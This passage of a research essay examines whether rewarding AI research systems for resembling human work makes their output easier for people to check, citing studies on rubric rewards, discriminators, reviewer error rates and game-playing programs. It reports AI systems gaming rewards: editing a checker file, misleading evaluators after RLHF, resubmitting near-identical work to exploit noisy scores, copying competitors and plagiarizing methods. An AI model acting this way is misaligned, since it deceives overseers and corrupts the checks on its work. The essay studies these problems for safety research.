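Some researchers chose text overlap as the reward because running real software is expensive and many projects have no environment ready to run it in. Prominent later systems do run the code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes DeepSWE, which is rewarded only for verified completion of the task, and Qwen3-Coder, which trained on 20,000 environments in parallel. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has a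 model plant bugs for itself to fix and specifies each bug with test files and a test script, so the repair does not have to match a human patch. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, concludes that rewards from running code are the most dependable and that similarity is most useful as extra guidance when other feedback is scarce.

But software researchers who rewarded correctness instead of resemblance to human examples still needed a way to prefer a good patch to one that merely passes the tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests cannot separate two attempts that both pass, and that many tests are unreliable because models write them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds that a system may learn shortcuts that exploit the test suite, and it supplements the tests with rubrics that score the system's work along the way.

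### Rubrics drawn from published papers

A test suite can't check a research plan. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead took their grading criteria from published papers and trained a model to write plans that met them.

A language model read each paper and picked out up to three insights. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem the authors had faced, 15 rubric items that a good plan should satisfy, and a reference solution based on the paper. A second model cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best candidate from each paper. The machine-learning part of the training data had 6,872 goals, each from a different conference paper.

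During training, the model saw only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model, from before training, graded it. The grader had no more ability than the planner had started with, but it could see the rubric and the reference solution, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. It began by listing the plan's weaknesses, because Goel and colleagues had found that graders of this size were otherwise too lenient. It then checked the part of the plan relevant to each rubric item against seven general guidelines, covering matters such as detail, justification and cost. An item counted as satisfied only if that part broke none of them. The reward was

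reward = satisfied items / all items − 1 if the plan breaks the format

A plan that satisfies seven items out of ten earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long.

This reward leaves the wording free, but whether it also leaves the method free depends on the rubric items. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Several items restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others require the plan to imitate the way people learn tools by trial and error, or to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. These look more like features of the paper's own solution, and a plan that reached the goal in another way would lose those points. A rubric can therefore unintentionally anchor the design to the paper's method. However, experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for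 a good plan, so this probably affects a minority of them.

In the main evaluation, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original. They also thought it was sounder and met the requirements better. But they chose it only 43.7% of the time when judging which plan made it clearer what to do, how and why, and only 36.4% of the time when judging feasibility. Training with criteria drawn from human papers improved the plans overall but, if anything, made them a little harder to follow.

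Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at judging cost and effort. It also became easier to fool as training went on. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising but a stronger model's scores no longer kept pace, and the later plans contained unnecessary detail. The team used the version from step 100.

Two side experiments on a smaller model tested other anchors. Training the model to copy the reference solutions cut the share of rubric items it satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model picked up the references' style, even opening with the same word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. This is weak evidence against copying good human plans, because the references were vague machine-written summaries that satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items. In the other experiment, adding a KL penalty to the rubric reward lowered the share from 29.7% to 23.3%. The penalty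 kept the model close to its own earlier version, which was not very good at planning.

### A discriminator beside the correctness score

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell human outputs from a system's outputs. It can find the differences by itself, whereas a rubric requires someone to decide in advance what matters about the human examples. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which presents a way for a system to learn a task from expert demonstrations without any reward signal. The method adapts generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images in which one network generates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. In the imitation version, the learner improves by behaving in ways that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's.

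Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine this with a check for correctness:

reward = correct × D(φ(output))

Here "correct" is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human produced the output. The function φ selects which part of the output the discriminator receives, such as the final code without the reasoning that led to it. The system and the discriminator train together, so the discriminator can learn to detect new ways the system has learned to imitate human work.

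A perfect discriminator has a simple formula. If humans produce a given output with probability H and the system produces it with probability P, then

D = H / (H + P)

In the earlier three-design example, humans chose the strange design 1% of the time, and the system with the weakest KL penalty chose it 90% of the time. If every design passes the check, D is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01, for the strange design, and 0.97 for the design that humans choose 60% of the time and the system chooses 2% of the time. A system that matches the human proportions gets 0.5 for every design. The reward therefore discourages overusing a design more than it discourages strangeness, and a strange design is not penalized if the system uses it as rarely as people do. However, a design that no human has ever used has a D of zero, so it gets no reward even when it is correct.

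Developers can multiply the two terms instead of adding them as "score + λ × resemblance". Damani and colleagues found that this made little difference in bug fixing, but the product did much better in a task that was easy to cheat on, because the sum still rewarded cheating solutions for passing the check. With a product, developers also don't have to choose λ, but there is still a trade-off between correctness and resemblance. The expected reward is the system's pass rate times a measure of its closeness to the human distribution, which is at most 0.5. A system that passes 90% of the time with a closeness of 0.3 earns 0.27, while one that passes 60% of the time with a closeness of 0.5 earns 0.30, so training would favour the less accurate system.

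Accuracy still rose in their experiments. On the first task, fixing bugs in competition programs with 22,000 human fixes as examples, it rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits closely matched human edits in size. A model trained on the tests alone reached about the same accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A model trained only to fool the discriminator made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate, so editing style was evidently much easier to imitate than correctness.

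The second task was writing short stories. There is no correct story, so instead of a correctness check, a language model judged whether the system's story was better than a human one. The system's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. A system trained on this judgment alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated 1% of the time. Models trained on the flawed check, with or without a KL penalty, cheated more than 96% of the time. Damani and colleagues explain that a KL penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, whereas the discriminator scores the whole answer.

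The penalties in that comparison were also very weak, with a largest β of 0.01. At that value, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original model's odds of a cheat that scores 1 over an honest failure that scores 0 by e¹⁰⁰. The comparison therefore shows that weak penalties fail here, but not what a strong one would do. The examples in this task also came from an OpenAI model, o4-mini, rather than from humans, and about 10% of them cheated. In theory, a perfect discriminator would push the system towards the same 10%, because the reward is highest when the system matches its examples, including their faults. The system cheated less than that, which is encouraging, but a laboratory that used published papers as examples could not rely on its system to copy fewer of their bad habits.

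The choice of φ largely determines which features of the output the anchor keeps close to the human examples. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the system's stories swung up and down during training. Its feedback was more useful when it received another language model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. For research, φ could pass on the layout of a paper, the concepts in its argument or the design of its experiments. It could also leave out the system's reasoning, as it did in the bug-fixing and puzzle tasks, to avoid training that reasoning to look human.

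This kind of training is hard to keep stable. Damani and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy reached 80%, so that it would not get too far ahead of the model being trained, and kept old outputs in its training data so that it could still recognize them. They also had an automatic check and thousands of examples for every task. Research usually has plenty of examples but no automatic check.

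### Rewards for expert approval

A model of expert judgement could supply a reward where no check exists, because experts can judge an idea before anyone tests it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate machine-generated hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. Each scientist rated five hypotheses on qualities including novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

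The team turned these ratings into pairs, in which the same scientist had rated one hypothesis above another, and trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on them. The model gives each hypothesis a score r, and the training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If one hypothesis scores one point higher than another, it should win a comparison between them about 73% of the time. Training includes an extra term that pushes two hypotheses' scores further apart when the scientist rated them further apart.

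On new pairs, the version for biology agreed with the scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Bao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27% over the strongest existing judges, or 14 percentage points on average. Those judges scored each hypothesis separately, and most did little better than chance. The new model's lead is much smaller over general-purpose language models that compared two hypotheses directly. These agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, though their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question. As a human benchmark, the team found that independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. This benchmark is useful but not directly comparable, because the reviewers were judging whole papers.

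A reward from this model would favor hypotheses that scientists are likely to approve of. It would not compare a hypothesis with one that a human wrote, so a hypothesis unlike any human's could score well if scientists would find it novel and plausible. It would not measure legibility either, because an expert can like a hypothesis without being able to find its errors.

Approval and resemblance do overlap, though. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Rewarding feasibility and probability would therefore steer a system towards familiar ideas, while rewarding novelty would steer it away from them. Bao and colleagues warn that their model captures current taste, which will change as fields develop. They did not use it to train a system that generates hypotheses.

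Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the measure of approval in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained judges to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger of their two main judges was right 82.7% of the time. They used the smaller one to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas for a given paper. The model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

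The trained model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time, according to a panel of three other language models. The figure was 73.0% when the judge used in training was the same language model without any training on citations. So most of the gain came from training with a judge at all, and the citation data added a smaller amount. Tong and colleagues note that nobody has carried out the ideas, and that citations are an imperfect signal because some important papers attract few at first.

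### Deciding which examples are near

All of these rewards need human work to learn from or compare with, but a new research problem has no human solution yet. Text overlap cannot score a patch for a bug that nobody has fixed. Rubrics like those Goel and colleagues use come from papers that already contain a solution. Si and colleagues' resemblance score has the same limit because it compares a system's decisions with those in a human paper on the same question.

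A discriminator or a model of expert taste will score anything, including work on a problem it has never seen. The score for such work depends on how well the model generalises from older examples. Ho and Ermon faced a version of this problem in 2016. In a large environment, a limited set of demonstrations omits most possible situations and actions, and a learner that matched the demonstrations exactly would avoid all of these simply because they were not in the data. Ho and Ermon therefore penalised differences from the expert smoothly, which in effect lets the learner treat some unseen actions as close enough to the expert's.

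Tong and colleagues also trained a set of judges on computer science papers alone. In mathematics, the larger judge's accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points over the untrained model, compared with 9.8 points for the judge trained on all fields. In physics, it rose by 6.5 points instead of 16.8. In both fields, training on computer science alone produced only a little more than a third of the improvement from training on all fields. Bao and colleagues found that separate models for biology and social science, where they had plenty of ratings, beat a general model, but in chemistry and medicine, where they had fewer, the general model sometimes won.

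Someone also has to decide in what respect an automated researcher's output should be close to a human example. A one-line summary of the 78-point method from the running example, "reweights the training examples in three stages", would fit many published methods, so a discriminator that saw only the summary might well classify the method as human work. The full eleven-term formula, however, would match nothing in the human record. The method's resemblance could therefore be 0.8 or 0.2, depending on what information φ keeps. If a language model writes the summary, as one did for the stories, it may describe the strange parts in familiar words, and the reward would then not reflect what would confuse a reviewer.

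## Does resembling human work make research easier to check?

Even an accurate measure of resemblance would be useful only if reviewers found human-like research easier to check, and nobody has tested that directly. Indirect evidence suggests that human-like wording and layout do little to help people find errors and can make weak work look better than it is. Familiar concepts and experimental designs might help more, because reviewers know what usually goes wrong with them, but there is less evidence about these.

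### Unfamiliar errors and hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the main reasons to expect an anchor to help, although they do not propose one. They examine a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe to deploy. They argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing but wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The research includes judgements that have no clear standard of success and on which people are systematically unreliable, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about real-world behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in those judgements to be harder to find in agents' work than in people's.

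Research that resembles human work may be easier to check, partly because agents may make mistakes that people would not. In one example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer may not think to check the name because a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake. An anchor that compared such details with human examples might discourage it.

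Agents may also use arguments built on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data, which people cannot follow well enough to find the errors. Anchoring agents to human concepts would discourage these arguments, including correct ones, and Bowkis and colleagues think that making superhuman systems safe may depend on some of those.

There is some evidence that AI errors differ from human ones. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared programs by human developers with programs by three language models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, leftover debugging values and high-risk security flaws. The human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. The comparison does not show that reviewers miss the models' errors more often, and some of those errors, such as unused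 code, are fairly easy to spot.

Bowkis and colleagues also make an opposing argument. When people reward research they approve of, the system loses reward for errors they notice but not for errors they miss. Training therefore removes the noticeable errors, so the more heavily developers train a system for approval, the more its remaining errors will be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

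### Which argument applies to a resemblance reward?

This second argument also applies to a resemblance reward. The reward does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the output, but the human examples have usually passed review already. Suppose people write 100 draft papers, of which 60 are sound, 20 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. Reviewers reject 90% of the drafts with obvious errors, 20% of those with subtle errors and none of the sound ones. The 78 published papers then include 2 with an obvious error and 16 with a subtle one.

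If a system matched the published papers exactly, about 23% of its papers would contain an error, compared with 40% of the human-written drafts. But the same reviewers would catch only 28% of its faulty papers, compared with 55% of the faulty drafts, because the system would have learned from papers whose errors those reviewers had missed.

Training a system to match published papers limits how well it hides errors, because hiding them better than those papers do would make its output a worse match. Training for reviewers' approval has no such limit, because the system gains whenever it replaces an error that reviewers notice with one they miss.

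In practice, developers would combine resemblance with an outcome reward. Training would then reinforce hacks that raise the benchmark score without much reducing resemblance, and so favour hacks that the resemblance measure cannot detect. If the measure relies on wording and layout, a reviewer who relies on them too will miss the same hacks. A measure that compares methods and decisions may detect hacks that a hurried reviewer would miss, as the discriminator apparently did in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. The objection about hidden errors therefore largely applies to an anchor on form, while an anchor on design has more of the benefit described in the argument about unfamiliar errors.

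Resembling human work can make research only somewhat easier to check, because human papers are hard to check too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training the reviewers helped little. If an automated researcher wrote papers exactly like a person's, reviewers would probably still miss most of the errors.

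### When good writing stops being a signal

Readers have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sign is still reliable when a language model helps with the writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers written with a model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human-written abstracts and of abstracts rewritten by a model.

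The study measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a proxy for quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Promotional language also followed this pattern.

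In ChEnected's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, Mathijs De Vaan, who led the study, says reviewers have more articles to evaluate, including weaker ones "that look really good on the outside". Researchers' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, after they began using language models.

The study is observational, so it cannot show that the models caused the reversal. Researchers with weaker results may have relied on them more. The detection method also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, and the study covers only models available before mid-2024. Complex writing is also not necessarily legible, since long sentences usually make a paper harder to read. But polished prose was a useful signal only while it was hard to produce, so the result is a reason for caution about anchoring AI research to the form of human work.

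People who evaluated language models' answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) used similar shortcuts, relying heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Anchoring a model to the form of human work could increase all three without improving its answers.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for seeming right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a score that imitates people's judgements. The starting models had learned to copy example answers, which for the programming task were reference solutions to the problems. The experiment therefore also comes closest to comparing human-like outputs with outputs shaped by a reward.

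The team then trained the programming model further, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These tests stood in for human judgement, since a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests.

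Before the model's extra training, the students accepted 29.6% of its wrong programs. Afterwards they accepted 47.9%, although they spent slightly longer on each one. Their overall approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely improved. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the common errors that the students usually looked for first.

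The flawed reward seems to have done more to hide the model's errors than the move away from human solutions, which was not enough to hide them by itself. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

In a second task, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. These results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but could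 not check whether it was true.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two reward models. They used a newer language model and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they cut the story again but kept their other changes, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team replied that many developers cut long texts during training, and that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

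The programming result is better supported, but it also has problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not test it. They also accept that, in general, training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

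### Resemblance by copying

The easiest way to resemble human research is to copy it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were published showcases, consisting of four proposals from a 2024 study led by Chenglei Si and ten papers from an early version of The AI Scientist.

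The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant the document had taken much of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi sent every document scored 4 or 5 to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. A score of 4 or 5 was confirmed for 24% of the documents, or 36% including cases where the earlier papers' authors did not reply. None of the documents acknowledged its source.

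One of the AI proposals in the 2024 study described a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected. The rest of the method also matched that paper's. The expert reviewers did not notice, probably because Si's team had asked them to judge novelty and feasibility, not to search for a source. They rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones.

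Automated checks did little better. When GPT-4o disguised the methods of known papers, language models that could search the literature detected 51% to 69% of the copies. The same models detected 89% when they were given the source paper, so most of the difficulty was in finding it. Two other tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, found none of the 36 copies they were given.

Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume copying, which may have inflated the scores, and they had no human-written proposals for comparison. The proposals also came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, the systems copied without any reward for resembling human work, and such a reward would give them another reason to copy. A copied method can be easy to understand for someone who knows the original. In these cases, the new wording hid the connection, so reviewers couldn't benefit from already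 knowing the method, and the research added little that was new.

### Inside three automated research runs

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact published three case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six agents worked for about 16 hours on a research task. They submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a leaderboard ranked them by score. To see what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goal. A second model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

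In the first run, agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without damaging its other abilities. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had done valuable work. Questioning the agents revealed some cheating. One agent decided that the final scores were noisy and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to try for a lucky result. Another abandoned its own work to copy a competitor.

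Human-like outputs would probably not have helped here, because the cheating appeared only in the sequence of submissions and each one could look ordinary. Anchoring research decisions to human examples might have discouraged the repetition, but people also rerun experiments and report the best result, so the examples might well have contained the same fault.

The agents in the second run had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a correct and useful method. But their descriptions became steadily harder to understand, and one late title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". Anchoring the wording to human examples could have helped, provided that the clearer description was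 also accurate.

In the third run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had been adopting opinions from Anthropic's model Claude. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the language models judging it could score the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it to get a higher score. When the researchers told them to try new things, they made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting.

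The team also gave the agents a draft written by a human researcher, hoping they would build on it. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and dropped it. This is a small but direct example of a system abandoning a human-made starting point when other work earns more reward. More human-like prose would not have made the run easier to inspect either, since the output was already an ordinary blog post.

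The researchers also made the opposite mistake when they dismissed a repeat of the third run as worthless. The questions showed that one agent had spent part of that run collecting and analysing data from a research forum.

These are only three runs, and the agents could have lied when questioned. The team also suspects that setting the third run's conclusion in advance encouraged the cheating. But in two of the three runs, reviewers needed to know what the agents had done between submissions, which they could not have learned from the submissions themselves, however clearly written.

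A larger experiment found much the same about finished papers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model checked the work of automated research systems for hidden methodological faults, such as selectively chosen results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that the model was right 53.7% of the time overall when it had only the paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. The auditor was not human, but human reviewers would face the same problem if the paper left out the evidence of the fault.

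### Flawed examples and trusting reviewers

Human examples contain human errors. Reviewers miss most of the errors in test manuscripts, and Cotroneo and colleagues found characteristic faults in human code. Rewarding an automated researcher for resembling such examples would tend to preserve their faults, though this is untested. Developers could choose better examples, but they would need a way to identify them other than the review process that missed the errors.

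The supply of human examples is also becoming partly AI-written. Liang et al. (2025) estimated from changes in word use that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. De Vaan estimates that around 30% of papers on arXiv, a large preprint archive, contained AI writing by the end of that year. These estimates measure wording, so a person may still have designed and run the research. The change would most affect a developer who anchored only form. Using papers from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would avoid most of the problem but exclude much of the research on current AI systems. No evidence yet shows how mixing human and AI-written examples affects legibility.

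A third concern is that reviewers may check work less closely when it looks familiar. The evidence is indirect and mixed. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) asked participants to review four pieces of code each, most with planted bugs, and randomly varied the author's stated job title and AI use. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by a language model. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it.

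Both studies changed what reviewers believed about the author but kept the code the same, so neither tests whether human-looking work makes reviewers less careful. Expectations may matter, since experts in the plagiarism study who suspected copying found it in a proposal that earlier experts had passed.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two copies of the same model for the same time on the same research problems. One would receive only an outcome reward, and the other would also receive a reward for resembling human work. Reviewers would then check papers from both without knowing which copy wrote each one. A third copy, anchored only to the form of human papers, would show whether any benefit came from the writing or from the research itself, and human papers would provide a baseline.

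The researchers should match papers on the same problem with similar benchmark scores, so that reviewers don't just prefer the better results. But if the anchor lowers performance, matching pairs the anchored system's best work with the other system's average work, so the researchers should also compare unmatched papers.

Next, the researchers would plant known errors. To test AI reviewers, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. A test of anchored research should include omissions, because a paper can look complete to somebody who knows the usual format. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also grades its planted errors by type and subtlety, which would let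 the researchers put equally difficult errors into both sets of papers.

Planted errors can show whether an anchor makes human-style errors easier to find, but people design them, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that people would never think of. Experts with no time limit would therefore also have to search the original papers, logs and code for mistakes the systems made themselves. To ensure the right answer is known, the experiment could use problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for related experiments.

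Each reviewer would have a fixed time, perhaps two hours, to take the three tests of legibility: explain the method, predict its result in a new case and find the errors. The researchers would also record false alarms and ask reviewers how confident they were. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored well. If the anchor raised reviewers' confidence without helping them find more errors, it would do harm. It would also be a bad sign if reviewers found more of the planted errors but fewer of the system's own errors.

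The experiment would be feasible. Suppose reviewers find 30% of the planted errors in ordinary AI papers, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. By a standard calculation, they would need about 350 opportunities to find an error in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With five errors in each paper, that is about 70 reviews per group, or 280 hours for two groups at two hours per review. The true number would be higher because errors in the same paper are not independent. For comparison, Wen, Zhong and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation.

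## How much performance is lost by staying close to human behaviour?

The clearest measurements of how much performance is lost by staying close to human behaviour come from board and card games, where records of human play are plentiful and a program's strength is easy to test. The results vary widely. In Go, a program trained without human games became far stronger than one trained to copy them. In Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate, programs kept close to human play beat programs that weren't. There is less evidence from language models, but one developer reports only a slight loss in performance from making a model's reasoning more readable.

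### Learning Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. To find out what human games contribute, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large database of human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

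In positions from professional games, the second network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time. The self-play network's first choice matched 49.0% of the time after three days of training, although it had beaten the human-trained player within the first 24 hours. The self-play network was also better at judging human positions, predicting the results of professional games with a smaller error.

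A gap of five percentage points in agreement with the professionals is small for such a large difference in strength. A larger and stronger self-play network, trained for 40 days, was slightly more human-like than the smaller one, agreeing with the professionals 51.3% of the time. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner sequences, then played previously unknown variations more often.

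Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero beat it in 89 of 100 games. Starting from human games may have limited Master's performance, even though later training could move it away from human play, but the hand-designed features could also explain the result.

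None of these programs was penalised for departing from human play. The comparison therefore includes programs that copy people and programs that ignore them, but not the case that matters most for anchoring, a system that tries to win while staying close to human play.

### Searching ahead with a penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two aims. Self-play programs, they point out, often play in ways that people find hard to understand even when they can question the program and inspect its analysis. Their own programs start from a network that imitates human players. They then look ahead and choose moves to maximise

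expected result − λ × KL(program‖imitator)

This is the same KL penalty, with λ in place of β, but the program applies it each time it chooses a move instead of during training. The team calls this kind of search piKL.

Monte Carlo tree search, the standard search method in chess and Go, already contains a similar pull toward the imitator's moves. It explores one line of play at a time, and at each position it follows the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the imitator's probability for the move and shrinks as the search tries that move more often. Jacob and colleagues only had to vary the size of the bonus.

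For chess, the team used Maia, a set of networks that each imitate players within a narrow range of ratings. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves alone and 54.3% with search. When the team made the bonus too small, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, the imitator predicted 57.8% of moves alone and 58.5% with search, but 57.1% when the bonus was too small. Most settings made the program both stronger and more human-like than the imitator. With some, it won more than 90% of its games against the imitator while predicting human moves better.

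Searching for winning moves can make a program play more like people, probably because strong players plan ahead, while an imitation network chooses a move by something like instant judgement. Maia falls hundreds of rating points short of the 1900-rated players it copies, and search supplies some of the missing planning. Consistent with this, search added 1.1 points of accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 but only 0.2 for those around 1100, who presumably plan less.

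An anchored program that beats an imitator may still be weaker than an unanchored one. The imitator did no searching, so the anchored program also used more computation. Measuring the performance lost to anchoring would require a comparison with an unanchored program that used the same amount of computation, and the chess and Go experiments did not include one. The loss in both games is presumably large, since self-play programs are far stronger than any person.

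### Hanabi and Diplomacy

The experiments in two other games did include unanchored search. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 two-player games, in which people had averaged 15.9 points, and then let both players search with various penalties.

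| Penalty (λ) | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | about the same as imitation | 15.2 |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |

At λ = 10, the program resembled people as closely as the imitator did and scored nearly twice as much, close to the human average. The imitator did badly partly because it had learned from games that contained bad moves, and partly because it picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it occasionally blundered. When it always played its most probable move instead, its score rose to 19.7, so much of the benefit of search came from avoiding disastrous moves.

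More surprisingly, a light penalty beat no penalty, by 23.1 to 20.2. The search used a second network to guess the hidden cards. That network had learned from the imitator's games, so its guesses probably became less reliable as play became less human. Each player's search also assumed that the partner would play like the imitator, which was less true without a penalty. An older version of the search, which calculates the possible hidden cards exactly, scored 23.5 with one player searching and no penalty. This was slightly more than the anchored program scored with one player searching and guessed cards. So the anchor helped mainly by keeping play in situations where the program's estimates were accurate.

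Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and players can order their units to support someone else's, so it is very hard to win without cooperating. The researchers used a version in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Against six copies of the imitator, piKL at λ = 0.1 scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator did and predicted human moves equally well. At λ = 0.001, it beat unanchored search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Jacob and colleagues also tested their programs in a mixed pool of agents, where the average score was 29.9% at λ = 0.01, 32.9% at 0.001, 31.8% at 0.0001 and 31.7% without a penalty. Only the strongest of these penalties, λ = 0.01, reduced the score. The apparent gain at 0.001 could be chance, because each figure has a standard error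 of 0.7 points.

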